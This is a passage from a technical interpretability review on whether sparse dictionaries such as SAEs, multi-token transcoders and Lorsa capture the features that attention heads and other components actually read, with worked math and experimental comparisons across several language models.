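Σ_i d_i Σ_j P_i(t, j) a_i(x_j), with P_i = c_i1 A_1 + c_i2 A_2 + ...

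where d_i is the output direction of feature i, A_h is the attention pattern of head h, and c_ih is the feature's weight on that head. Because an MTC borrows the heads' patterns, it can't explain why they attend where they do.

The researchers trained MTCs with 100,000 features on single layers of the 18-layer model. One feature attended to items that break a pattern, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Many induction features had almost the same head loading vector, concentrated on known induction heads. These features share an attention pattern and differ only in the information they move.

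Jermyn and colleagues found that these groups vary smoothly in size, with no gap between small and large, and the value SAE on layers 4 and 10 gave the same result. They had thought the groups might come in two sizes, because a rule that links one particular earlier token to one prediction needs a single value feature, while general copying needs many. A dictionary that paired each attention pattern with exactly one value feature would have to repeat many patterns.

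They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Some loss was inevitable because the single-head version is a special case of the ordinary MTC, but a gap this large suggests that many features depend on several heads at once, so their reader is a group of value matrices rather than a single one. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) gives each head of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, its own encoder so that the heads' features do not mix. The decoder still combines all the heads, so this method is less restrictive than the single-head MTC.

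### Reusing features learned for reconstruction

The Apollo researchers predicted that a dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations would miss the features that the model uses. Jermyn and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They asked whether the "where" and "what" of attention are coupled, meaning that features learned together with how attention moves them describe the layer better than features learned without that information.

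They first compared MTC features informally with ordinary SAE features, passing each SAE feature through whichever head moved it most in each context. The MTC features looked somewhat cleaner. They took this modest difference as weak evidence of coupling. Restricting SAE features to one head favoured the MTC, although choosing that head afresh for each context favoured the SAE.

Then they trained one encoder with two decoders. The first decoder reconstructed the encoder's input, as in any SAE. The second predicted the attention output, moving each feature through a single head that stayed the same in every context. Training alternated between the two tasks on the same text, but only reconstruction errors changed the encoder, so the attention decoder had to use features learned for reconstruction.

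The reused features were substantially harder to interpret than those of an ordinary MTC or a single-head MTC. Many attended broadly, without a clear target, and others responded to several unrelated things. The reused encoder did somewhat better than the single-head MTC when very few features were active and the error was high. Everywhere else it was comparable or substantially worse. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the two parts of attention are probably coupled in real models and that researchers should study them together.

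The result fits the Apollo researchers' prediction, but it doesn't show that reconstruction and attention need conflicting directions. Suppose 60 features are active at a token and the layer's heads copy only 20 of them. A dictionary that reconstructs the stream needs all 60, while an MTC needs only those 20, even if they are the same in both. The reconstruction dictionary then looks three times worse on L0 because it also represents the 40 features that the heads don't copy.

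A difference in how features move could have a similar effect. Suppose one head copies "this token is Mary" to the next token, and another copies it to places where the text needs a name. An MTC can learn two features with the same encoder direction and different heads. Listing that direction twice wouldn't improve reconstruction, so the reconstruction dictionary would have a single "Mary" element that must use one head for both movements, and the resulting attention would look fuzzy. This would explain why the SAE features looked almost as clean as the MTC's when the head could change with the context.

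To distinguish these explanations from a real conflict, researchers could remove the reused elements that barely affect the attention output, allow each remaining element several heads and output directions, and compare the errors again. If the reused encoder still had clearly higher error, its directions would be the likely cause.

The region where the reused encoder did better is also a reason to be cautious about the measurements. A single-head MTC could have copied the SAE's encoder exactly, so if it had been trained perfectly for L0 and error, it would have done at least as well everywhere. Either the training was imperfect or the penalty on total strength did not track L0 well. The gaps elsewhere may contain similar errors. Jermyn and colleagues asked readers to treat all of these results as preliminary experiments that a colleague might describe at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper.

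### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

An MTC takes its attention patterns from the model, but Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) learns its own. He, Wang and colleagues introduced Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (ICLR 2026). Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, trained to predict the layer's output from the same input. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement layer but set it aside because they could not train it well.

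Each Lorsa head reads one direction w_v from the stream and writes one direction w_o. If A_ij is its attention weight from token i to token j, its activation at token i is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

and it adds z_i w_o to the output. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations contribute, a fixed number K of them. This makes the value side as simple as possible. The attention side is not so simple, because the error rose sharply when the query and key dimension fell below that of the original heads. To save parameters, heads share their query and key matrices in groups, with 64 heads to a group in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B.

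| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate query-key circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25M and 18M | 64M and 512M |

A Lorsa group closely resembles an ordinary head. Without the limit on active heads, the group's value directions would be as arbitrary as those of any other linear reader. The limit favors value features that give a sparse description of what the group moves, so Lorsa could learn one feature for "red square" instead of separate features for "red" and "square", as an SAE tends to do.

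Sharing a query-key circuit among heads also weakens the link between the features that attract attention and the features the heads copy. Heads in one group often have related but distinct functions, but some groups show no clear theme. If 64 heads with unrelated functions share a circuit, the features that determine its attention needn't correspond to what any one head copies. He and colleagues list this as a significant limitation.

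They also tested whether Lorsa needs its own attention patterns. When the query and key weights started out random, 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output remained unexplained after training. When they started from the original model's weights, the figure was 11.2% if they were trained further and 12.4% if they were frozen. The researchers take this as evidence that Lorsa learns attention patterns that the original matrices lack. But training these weights removes only about a tenth of the error that remains when they are frozen, so most of the improvement over a 12-head description seems to come from splitting up the values.

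The comparison with SAEs on attention outputs was close. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations of features and then predict the features' behaviour from those explanations. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa's reconstruction error was generally higher, as expected, because an SAE receives the attention output it has to reconstruct, while Lorsa must predict that output from the residual stream. Most of the heads in Lorsa and most of the elements in the SAEs were dead, although Wang and colleagues later found that their initialization method reduces the number of dead heads in Lorsa as well.

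Lorsa's heads also support the finding that features span several original heads. In Pythia-160M, about half of Lorsa's heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more.

In Llama-3.1-8B, several value features can come from a single token. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads brought information about 36 to the last position. One responded to first numbers between 27 and 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

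### What one Lorsa head reads

He and colleagues examined one Lorsa head in Pythia-160M that predicts "you" by induction. To find what it reads, they trained an SAE on the layer's input and compared its features with each part of the head:

| Part of the head | Features it mainly reads |
| --- | --- |
| Query | "This token is X", where X is a word such as "with", "thank" or "do" |
| Key | "The previous token is X" and "this token is you" |
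| Value | "This token is you" or "your" |

The value shares a feature with the key but none with the query. All of these features came from one dictionary, so this head's queries, keys and values need different selections of features but don't obviously need different dictionaries.

However, the method was likely to find a match. For the value, the researchers looked for the SAE features most similar to w_v. For the query and key, they removed one SAE feature at a time and recorded the largest change in attention over a million tokens, so a few unusual tokens could determine the result. Such searches return the nearest features in the dictionary even if a direction outside it would fit better. Because the value has only one direction, a dictionary could always include an element that matches it exactly. The difficult cases would therefore involve many heads whose value directions crowd into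 the same subspace.

Researchers can now examine more heads this way. *Neuronpedia's Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs of Qwen3-1.7B in which Lorsa replaces attention and transcoders replace the MLPs. For each Lorsa head in a graph, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) used the same replacements in a chess model. Every replacement layer explained more than 60% of the variance in the original output, with lower values for attention in the middle layers.

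With these tools, researchers could count how often a head's key and value depend on the same feature, and how many features each needs to reach a fixed level of accuracy. They would need to repeat the counts with several random starting points, as for queries and keys.

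## How well does one residual-stream dictionary explain all its readers?

A single vector in GPT-2 small can have more than 200 readers, so giving each reader its own dictionary would take a lot of compute. One dictionary for all the readers would be much simpler, and there are good reasons to expect it to work.

### The case for sharing

A head or an MLP writes one vector at each token, and every later reader gets that same vector, whether the reader is a query matrix in the next layer or an MLP ten layers later. If a neuron that detects surnames always writes along one direction, every reader that uses the neuron's information must get it from that direction.

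Training also adjusts writers and readers together. A head that reads surnames at an angle to the direction the neuron writes gets a weaker signal, and often more interference from other features. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by turning either direction towards the other. If many readers depend on the written direction, it should end up suiting most of them.

A shared dictionary also makes circuits comparable across components. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a" earlier in a text about a trip to Zambia. The feature pair that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written the Zambian features there. When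 the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

The researchers could connect the two heads because one dictionary of 10 million features described both the first head's output and the second head's key. With separate dictionaries, they would first have had to match the features of one to those of the other, which is hard because SAE features vary with the random initialization of training.

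The argument from writing has a gap, though, because writing a vector only once doesn't determine how its readers divide it up. In Bushnaq's example, the model also writes the elephant vector only once, and both the elephant neuron and the size reader use it. Training might even favour this arrangement, since one write then supplies two kinds of circuit. Whether a shared dictionary is good enough is therefore an empirical question.

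### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

Attention scores are a demanding test, because each depends on two readers at once. In the method that Kamath and colleagues call QK attribution, each layer's residual stream has its own SAE, so all the heads in a layer share a dictionary. The method writes the stream vectors at the query token and the key token as

x_q = Σ_i a_i d_i + b + e_q

x_k = Σ_j a'_j d_j + b + e_k

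Here d_i is the direction of dictionary element i, and a_i and a'_j are the strengths at the two tokens. The vector b is the SAE's constant bias, and e_q and e_k are the errors, the parts of each vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. With W_QK short for W_Q^T W_K, the attention score x_q^T W_QK x_k multiplies out to

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a'_j (d_i^T W_QK d_j)

+ Σ_i a_i (d_i^T W_QK b) + Σ_j a'_j (b^T W_QK d_j) + b^T W_QK b

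+ e_q^T W_QK x_k + (x_q − e_q)^T W_QK e_k

The first line has one term for each pair of active features, the second contains the bias terms, and the third contains every term that involves an error. The sum is exact once layer normalisation is treated as a fixed linear map. If 100 elements are active at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs. A researcher sorts their terms by size and interprets the largest.

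The formula explains only one score, and the attention pattern also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for those tokens too, but they still have to look through the terms by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* had already used this expansion, but with the features of all the upstream dictionaries, which stay closer to what each component wrote. Kamath and colleagues tried two designs that also build up the stream from the outputs of separate layers, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until the error terms dominated. They therefore chose SAEs trained on the stream itself. As a result, their attributions through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

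One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". A small set of heads moves the name to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores combine a general match for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. The "Sally" in the prompt carries the information that it is the name of an aunt or uncle because earlier heads attended from it to "Aunt". They did so through a query feature for first names and a key feature for titles that precede names.

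With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", two pairs of query and key features contributed independently. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and an aunt-or-uncle feature in the query matched its counterpart in the key. Cross pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contributed little. The query-side bias also interacted with name features in the key, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever features are active in the query.

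### Changing a feature for one reader only

Attributions describe a score but don't prove that the model depends on the features. The usual test is to add or remove a feature's direction in the stream, but this changes the input of every later component. Kamath and colleagues changed it only inside the QK circuits of chosen heads. If a feature has strength a and direction d at a token, and s is the new scale, those heads compute the token's key as

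k = W_K (x + (s − 1) a d)

Their value matrices still receive the original x, as do all other components. Setting s to 0 removes the feature from the key, and negative values push the key in the opposite direction.

The researchers chose the 3 to 10% of heads that did most to carry information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from these heads' keys at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. The name was still available to copy because the values at "Sally" had not changed, but the heads no longer attended to it. Removing the features from the residual stream would have mixed the effect of changing the keys with the effects of changing what the MLPs and value matrices read.

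The intervention directly affects only one set of readers, but later heads receive the altered output and can react to it. Kamath and colleagues suspect that some of these later heads compensate by attending to the name themselves, because when the researchers froze the other heads' attention patterns, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads.

Like other interventions, this shows only that particular heads use something close to a given direction, not that the dictionary divides the stream the same way those heads do.

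Another example involves readers with opposite functions. Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group, the discordance heads, does so when they don't. They found little evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the one in the question. The same feature pairs affect both groups of heads with opposite signs. Banana with yellow raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while banana with red does the reverse.

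On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, only in the query input of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers 5 apart interacted with the feature for "5".

This is good evidence for sharing, because concordance and discordance heads have opposite functions but use the same elements of one dictionary. But their functions are closely related, and both groups mainly compare vectors. Kamath and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads, which doesn't depend on any dictionary. To the extent that a head only measures how similar two vectors are, its score is the same in every orthogonal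 basis, so a dictionary of colours and fruits would work no better or worse than many others.

Two features can be similar in a shared dictionary but dissimilar for a particular component that reads them. Luger and colleagues studied an attention head that attends to items that do not belong. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" a country, though one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Countries and their own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, but the average is −0.47 between this head's queries for countries and its keys for their cities.

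### Query specialists and key hubs

Individual prompts don't show how much of a shared dictionary the heads use overall. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimated this from the weights alone. They took published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and passed each element's direction through the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads. The score between element i as a query and element j as a key is

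s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

where d_head is the head's dimension. They then applied softmax over all the keys j, as if the head were choosing among thousands of tokens that each contained one feature.

An element is a query specialist if, in at least one head, the ten keys it attends to most receive more than 95% of its attention. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Liu and Deng explain that the criteria differ because keys compete for each query's attention, but queries do not compete for a key. They call the thresholds somewhat arbitrary and report looser ones too. The table gives averages over all layers.

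| Model | Query specialists (95%) | With a 50% threshold | Key hubs (25%) | With a 5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 59.3% | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 72.8% | 6.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 21.1% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

Many elements qualify in at least one head, though each head has only a few that do, so each feature has a special role for only a few readers. A working shared dictionary should look like this, with every head using a small part of it.

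Liu and Deng checked their labels by removing features while the model ran. In each test, they compared a labelled feature with an unlabelled one of similar size that was active on the same token. Removing a query specialist typically changed the relevant head's attention about 100 times as much as removing the unlabelled feature did. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37, but the changes were small, around 0.001 in the average attention from later tokens. Unlike the experiments on Haiku, these removals took the feature out of the stream for every reader, but each test measured the effect on only one head.

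The percentages are less reliable than the ablations. To compute s_ij, Liu and Deng normalised each direction separately, as if it were the whole stream. If a feature makes up a tenth of the normalised vector at each token, the pair's true contribution to the score is only a hundredth of the simulated one. A gap of 10 between two simulated scores would give one key 22,000 times the attention weight of the other. The true gap would be 0.1, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. Liu and Deng show that normalising hardly changes the ranking of features, but a threshold on attention also depends on the size of the scores. It would help to know how many random directions would pass as query specialists.

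The low figures for Llama are hard to interpret, partly because its SAEs have 32,768 elements, twice as many as those for Gemma-2-9B. Liu and Deng point out that a larger dictionary may split one feature into several weaker ones, none of which passes the threshold. More elements also compete in the softmax, and Llama may send more information to layers beyond the next one. The gap may therefore come from the readers or from the dictionary, and comparing dictionaries of different sizes on the same model would help to tell which.

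### Turning feature pairs into rules

If a shared dictionary suits a head, short rules about the dictionary's elements should predict the head's output. Friedman and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE on each head's output and took the input features from existing residual-stream SAEs. Under each rule, an output feature is active if some query feature is active at the current token and some key feature is active at that token or an earlier one. For instance, one first-layer feature follows the rule "If ... then".

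About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe most output features well, but that is a long description. The test was also lenient, because the rules only had to separate the 100 strongest activations from 100 cases where the feature was inactive, and it left out the weak activations in between.

Some rules must also specify which tokens must be absent. One feature marks the end of web addresses, following the rule ":// ... com", but a "twitter" token in the text suppresses it by drawing attention away. The paper's estimates of the share of features with such distractors range from over a quarter to a majority.

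The long lists may come from the form of the rules rather than from the dictionary. Friedman and colleagues assumed that the feature that attracts a head's attention is also the one the head copies. They acknowledge that this can fail, as when a head attends to the previous token because of its position and copies the fact that it is an adjective. Induction heads also break the assumption, since their keys and values depend on different features. Rules that use one feature for both attention and copying may therefore need many variants to cover behaviour that is simple when the two circuits are described separately.

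### A mismatched reader or a poor dictionary?

The main complaint about attributions from a shared dictionary is that a score often has many small terms and a sizeable error. Kamath and colleagues could not discover how Haiku computes its "correct answer" feature for a multiple-choice question, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. Kissane and colleagues had more success with a QK circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. Eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variance in scores over 100 prompts, and the entries involving errors explained about 15%. If these shares are additive, the remaining terms together explain about a quarter.

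Both symptoms could mean that the head divides the stream into different features than the dictionary does, or that the dictionary is not very good. Suppose a head's keys read the direction (0.71, 0.71) in the plane of colours and shapes, so that the head attends to red squares. Its query has one active feature with strength 1, and the key token represents a red square, at (1, 1).

| Dictionary | Feature pairs | Error term | Total score |
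| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Red square" | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| "Red" and "square" | 0.71 + 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| "Red" only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is complete but doesn't match the reader, so it produces extra pairs but no error. The third is incomplete, so half the score is in the error term. An exact dictionary never produces error terms, however badly it suits a reader. For example, the raw coordinates of GPT-2 small give up to 589,824 pairs and no error.

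In a trained SAE, however, a mismatch between the dictionary and a reader can show up as error instead of as many small pairs. If the reader uses a variable that takes 50 dictionary elements to express, the sparsity penalty may cause the SAE to leave that variable out. Allowing more active elements would shrink the error and bring back the small pairs.

A mismatch can also be impossible to see on any single prompt, as with the size reader in the four-animal example. Luger and colleagues found something similar in a head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. The head also attends in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, and the features involved in each case are entirely different. The "correct answer" feature is nearly orthogonal in the stream to other features for relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers'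 tentative best guess is that the head has one behaviour, which is to match content that the model has marked as relevant. If so, the dictionary has many separate features for what the head treats as one variable.

Attributions on single prompts can also miss the limits of a rule. Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the attributions pair features for those tokens. When the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the attributions had not shown.

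To tell a mismatch from a poor dictionary, a researcher needs to know how simple that head's score can be. One benchmark is the head's own singular directions, which Franco and Crovella used to write most scores as short sums. Another is the set of rank-one subcomponents into which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the query and key matrices. If the score is also complicated when written in terms of either benchmark, the head itself is probably complicated.

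If the score is simple by these measures but not in the shared dictionary, the next step is to train a dictionary for that head alone, with the same number of elements and several random starting points. The researcher can then count the pairs each dictionary needs to reproduce the attention pattern to a fixed accuracy. Counting pairs is fairer than counting active elements (L0), which would penalise the shared dictionary for elements that serve other readers and add almost nothing to this head's score. This may have happened when Jermyn and colleagues reused an encoder trained for reconstruction.

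Suppose the shared dictionary needs many more pairs than the head's own. What happens when the researcher improves it would then distinguish three causes:

| Change to the shared dictionary | Poor dictionary | Unsuitable training target | Conflict between readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More elements and better training, same loss | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Training on the outputs of all the readers together | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap remains for some readers |

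The middle column covers directions that have little variance but matter to a head. A dictionary of any realistic size neglects them if it is trained on reconstruction loss, but may not if it is trained on its downstream effect. Wynroe and Sharkey found some evidence of this. They could use a much smaller dictionary when they trained on attention patterns than when they trained on squared error.

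Larger dictionaries complicate the count of feature pairs. If an SAE splits one feature into two parallel elements that are active together, and does so on both the query and key sides, one pair becomes four. The researcher should merge such elements before counting, but only if they are nearly parallel in the stream itself. Elements that become parallel only after a head's projection, like the "relevant content" features in Haiku, have to stay separate because they are the sign of mismatch that the test is meant to detect.

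A researcher who already knows one variable that a head uses could run a test that takes less work. The contrastive method of Lee and colleagues gives that variable's directions in the head's queries and keys. The researcher could then count how many SAE elements it takes to reproduce those directions, and repeat the count with larger SAEs and with heads that use the same variable for a different purpose. If the count stays high for one head as the SAEs grow but falls for the others, that would point to a mismatch between the SAEs and that head.

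## Does training a dictionary on the network's output make it fit every reader?

Researchers can train an SAE on what the rest of the network does with the vector, to keep it from missing low-variance directions that a head uses. A dictionary that preserves the network's final output may not suit every reader, even though that output reflects every reader that matters to the model's predictions.

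### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the vector x at one layer with the SAE's version of it and let the frozen model finish its computation. Their training loss is

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ |a_i|

where y is the model's original output distribution, ŷ is the distribution after the replacement, a_i is the strength of element i, and φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The loss has no term for the error in x. A second version adds the squared error in the activations at every later layer.

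They trained dictionaries of 46,080 elements on the residual stream entering the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, then compared three that raised the model's loss by similar amounts. The loss without a dictionary was 3.139.

| Trained on | Active elements (L0) | Live elements | Increase in the model's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
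| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output cut the number of active elements by 60% but made the running time two to three and a half times as long. The reduction supports the Apollo researchers' view that many of an ordinary SAE's elements represent structure that the model doesn't use.

But the dictionary trained only on the output caused larger errors at every later layer than the ordinary SAE did. Its features also differed greatly between random seeds, while the other two losses gave similar features each time. Many dictionaries can therefore preserve the output while changing what individual readers receive.

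Adding the later layers to the loss removed most of this problem. I suspect it does this partly by bringing reconstruction back, because an error in x remains in the stream at every later layer unless something cancels it.

Later work reduced the compute the method needs and suggested a simpler explanation for its benefit. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and added output loss to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the damage to the model's loss by 20 to 50% and usually matched full end-to-end training, although it fell short when only 20 elements could be active. A rank-two adjustment captured more than half of the gain. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to share an error that is easy to correct without a new set of features. Feature quality improved on some tests and worsened on others.

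Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train only the last layer's dictionary on the output. Working backwards, they train each earlier dictionary to predict which elements of the next one will be active, and how strongly. Across eight models, the average KL divergence was 0.048, against 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs, and training took less than half as long. The next layer's dictionary takes the place of all the readers, so anything it leaves out has no influence on the dictionaries before it. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that a discarded feature may still be relevant to the output.

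### What the loss adds together

Suppose a dictionary rebuilds x with a small error e. Reader r's output changes by approximately J_r e, where the matrix J_r contains the derivatives of that output with respect to x. The squared size of the change is e^T G_r e, with G_r = J_r^T J_r, so G_r gives the weight that reader r places on each direction. If the loss adds up the squared changes of all the readers, it is

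e^T (G_1 + G_2 + ...) e = e^T M e

to second order. There is no first-order term because the loss has its minimum at e = 0. Only the sum M matters to training, and different sets of readers can have the same sum.

Take two readers. The first responds only along the unit vector u and the second only along the unit vector v, at an angle t to u. Then M = uu^T + vv^T, and multiplying out gives

M(u + v) = (1 + cos t)(u + v)

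M(u − v) = (1 − cos t)(u − v)

The eigenvectors of M, the directions it stretches without turning, are therefore u + v and u − v. If t is 60 degrees, their eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The first eigenvector is 30 degrees from each reader's direction and the second is 60 degrees from each, ignoring sign, so neither u nor v is an eigenvector. Changing the readers' weights can't make both of them eigenvectors, because eigenvectors of M with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular, and u and v are not.

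To see what the sum loses, let network A have u = (0.87, 0.5) and v = (0.87, −0.5). In network B, one reader outputs 1.22 times the first coordinate and the other outputs 0.71 times the second. The table gives the squared change in each reader's output for three errors.

| Error e | A, reader 1 | A, reader 2 | A, total | B, reader 1 | B, reader 2 | B, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
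| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.87 | 0.13 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The totals agree for every possible error, even though the two networks read different variables. A method for finding one basis that suits all the readers would need the individual matrices G_r, not just their sum.

The KL divergence in end-to-end training can distinguish even less. For small errors it is also a quadratic function of e, but it measures the combined effect on the output, so the readers' changes can cancel. If both readers in network A add their outputs to the same final score, the divergence depends only on (u + v) · e. An error of u − v adds nothing to the divergence, although it raises reader 1's output by 0.5 and lowers reader 2's by 0.5. This may be one reason Braun and colleagues' output-trained SAEs had such large errors at later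 layers.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, computed a matrix of this kind explicitly. They first found the principal components of a layer's activations, dropped those with almost no variance, and rescaled the rest to equal variance. Then they summed over all inputs and all features of the next layer:

M_jk = average over inputs of Σ_i J_ij J_ik

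where J_ij is the derivative of feature i in the next layer with respect to direction j in this one. The eigenvectors of M, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, form the new basis. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards.

The method worked on small networks. In an image classifier with ten classes, it found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the activation along that direction to the average for the correct group raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

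On GPT-2 small, the basis had little advantage over principal components. With either one, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the connections between features before the model's loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis's features were no easier to interpret. They suggest that they were wrong to assume that a language model has no more features than dimensions. A related cause may be that, as in the two-reader case, a basis made of eigenvectors would blend any readers whose directions were not perpendicular, even if the features were few enough. Replacing the next layer with the final one in the formula made little difference on the two small transformers they tried, which is what we would expect if the summing is the problem.

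### Can a sparse dictionary avoid the blending?

The elements of an SAE don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than dimensions. In network A, a sparse dictionary could therefore contain both an element along (0.58, 1), which changes only reader 1's output, and one along (0.58, −1), which changes only reader 2's. The output loss doesn't favor these elements, though, because any dictionary that rebuilds x exactly has zero error. The choice among such dictionaries depends on the sparsity penalty, which in turn depends on which vectors occur in the data.

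Real SAEs don't rebuild x exactly, and the readers do influence what an SAE keeps when it is trained on the network's output. For example, the layer with colour on its first axis and shape on its second, where the red square is at (1, 1), might be read by a red neuron and a square neuron in one network, and by one neuron for each object in another. If the loss penalises any change in a neuron's output and the SAE has no constant bias, training can replace each vector with the shortest one that leaves every neuron's output unchanged.

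| Object | Red and square neurons | One neuron per object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red square | "red square" at 1.41 | "red square" at 1.41 |
| Red circle | "red" at 1 | "red circle" at 1.41 |
| Blue square | "square" at 1 | "blue square" at 1.41 |
| Blue circle | nothing | "blue circle" at 1.41 |

Output training improves on an ordinary SAE, which would learn the four objects in both networks. But the first dictionary still has an element for the red square, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined element than for separate "red" and "square" elements. The red neuron therefore needs edges to two elements.

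If all six neurons are in one network, the only vectors that leave every neuron's output unchanged for these objects are the original ones. The dictionary again consists of the four objects, as it would with an ordinary SAE, and has no element for red. As the number of readers grows, they jointly determine more of the vector, and the output loss gets closer to a reconstruction loss. Adding "red" to the four objects would bring back the problem in Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes.

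### Readers with little effect

A reader's weight in M depends on the square of its effect. If reader 1 in network A has ten times the effect of reader 2, the leading eigenvector of M is within 0.3 degrees of u, and the other eigenvector accounts for less than 1% of the total weight. Dropping this second direction from the dictionary would hardly raise the loss. But reader 2 would then receive only the part of its signal that overlaps with reader 1's, and the dictionary would have no element for the variable reader 2 uses.

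Training also gives little weight to readers that rarely matter, because it averages over the data. If a head matters on only one token in a thousand, its average weight is a thousandth of its weight on that token. A dictionary trained on web text may be a poor fit for a head that works mainly on computer code, and training on code would give a different dictionary for the same layer.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to decide which elements are active on each input, so an element with a small strength can be selected if it has a large effect on the output. This helps when the vector varies little along a direction that matters. But it doesn't separate the readers, because a gradient of the output combines every path from x to the output.

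The average can also hide variation in the effect of a single element. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes removing one SAE element in many contexts and recording how the output scores change. The element's direction in the stream is fixed, but later computation can make the effect of removing it depend on the context.

A researcher could rescale the G_r so that all readers count equally. The dictionary would then also have to fit readers that barely affect the model's behaviour, and in a model with thousands of neurons reading each vector, these might take up most of its elements. Either weighting can be reasonable, but the researcher's choice between them changes which features the method returns.

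### One dictionary for every layer

The vector changes from layer to layer, so a dictionary trained at one layer may not suit the readers at later ones. Researchers have tested whether a single dictionary can cover many layers, mostly with reconstruction losses.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer of Pythia models, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. This SAE rebuilt the activations about as well as SAEs trained on one layer each. Since the stream carries information forward, they expected an element to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones.

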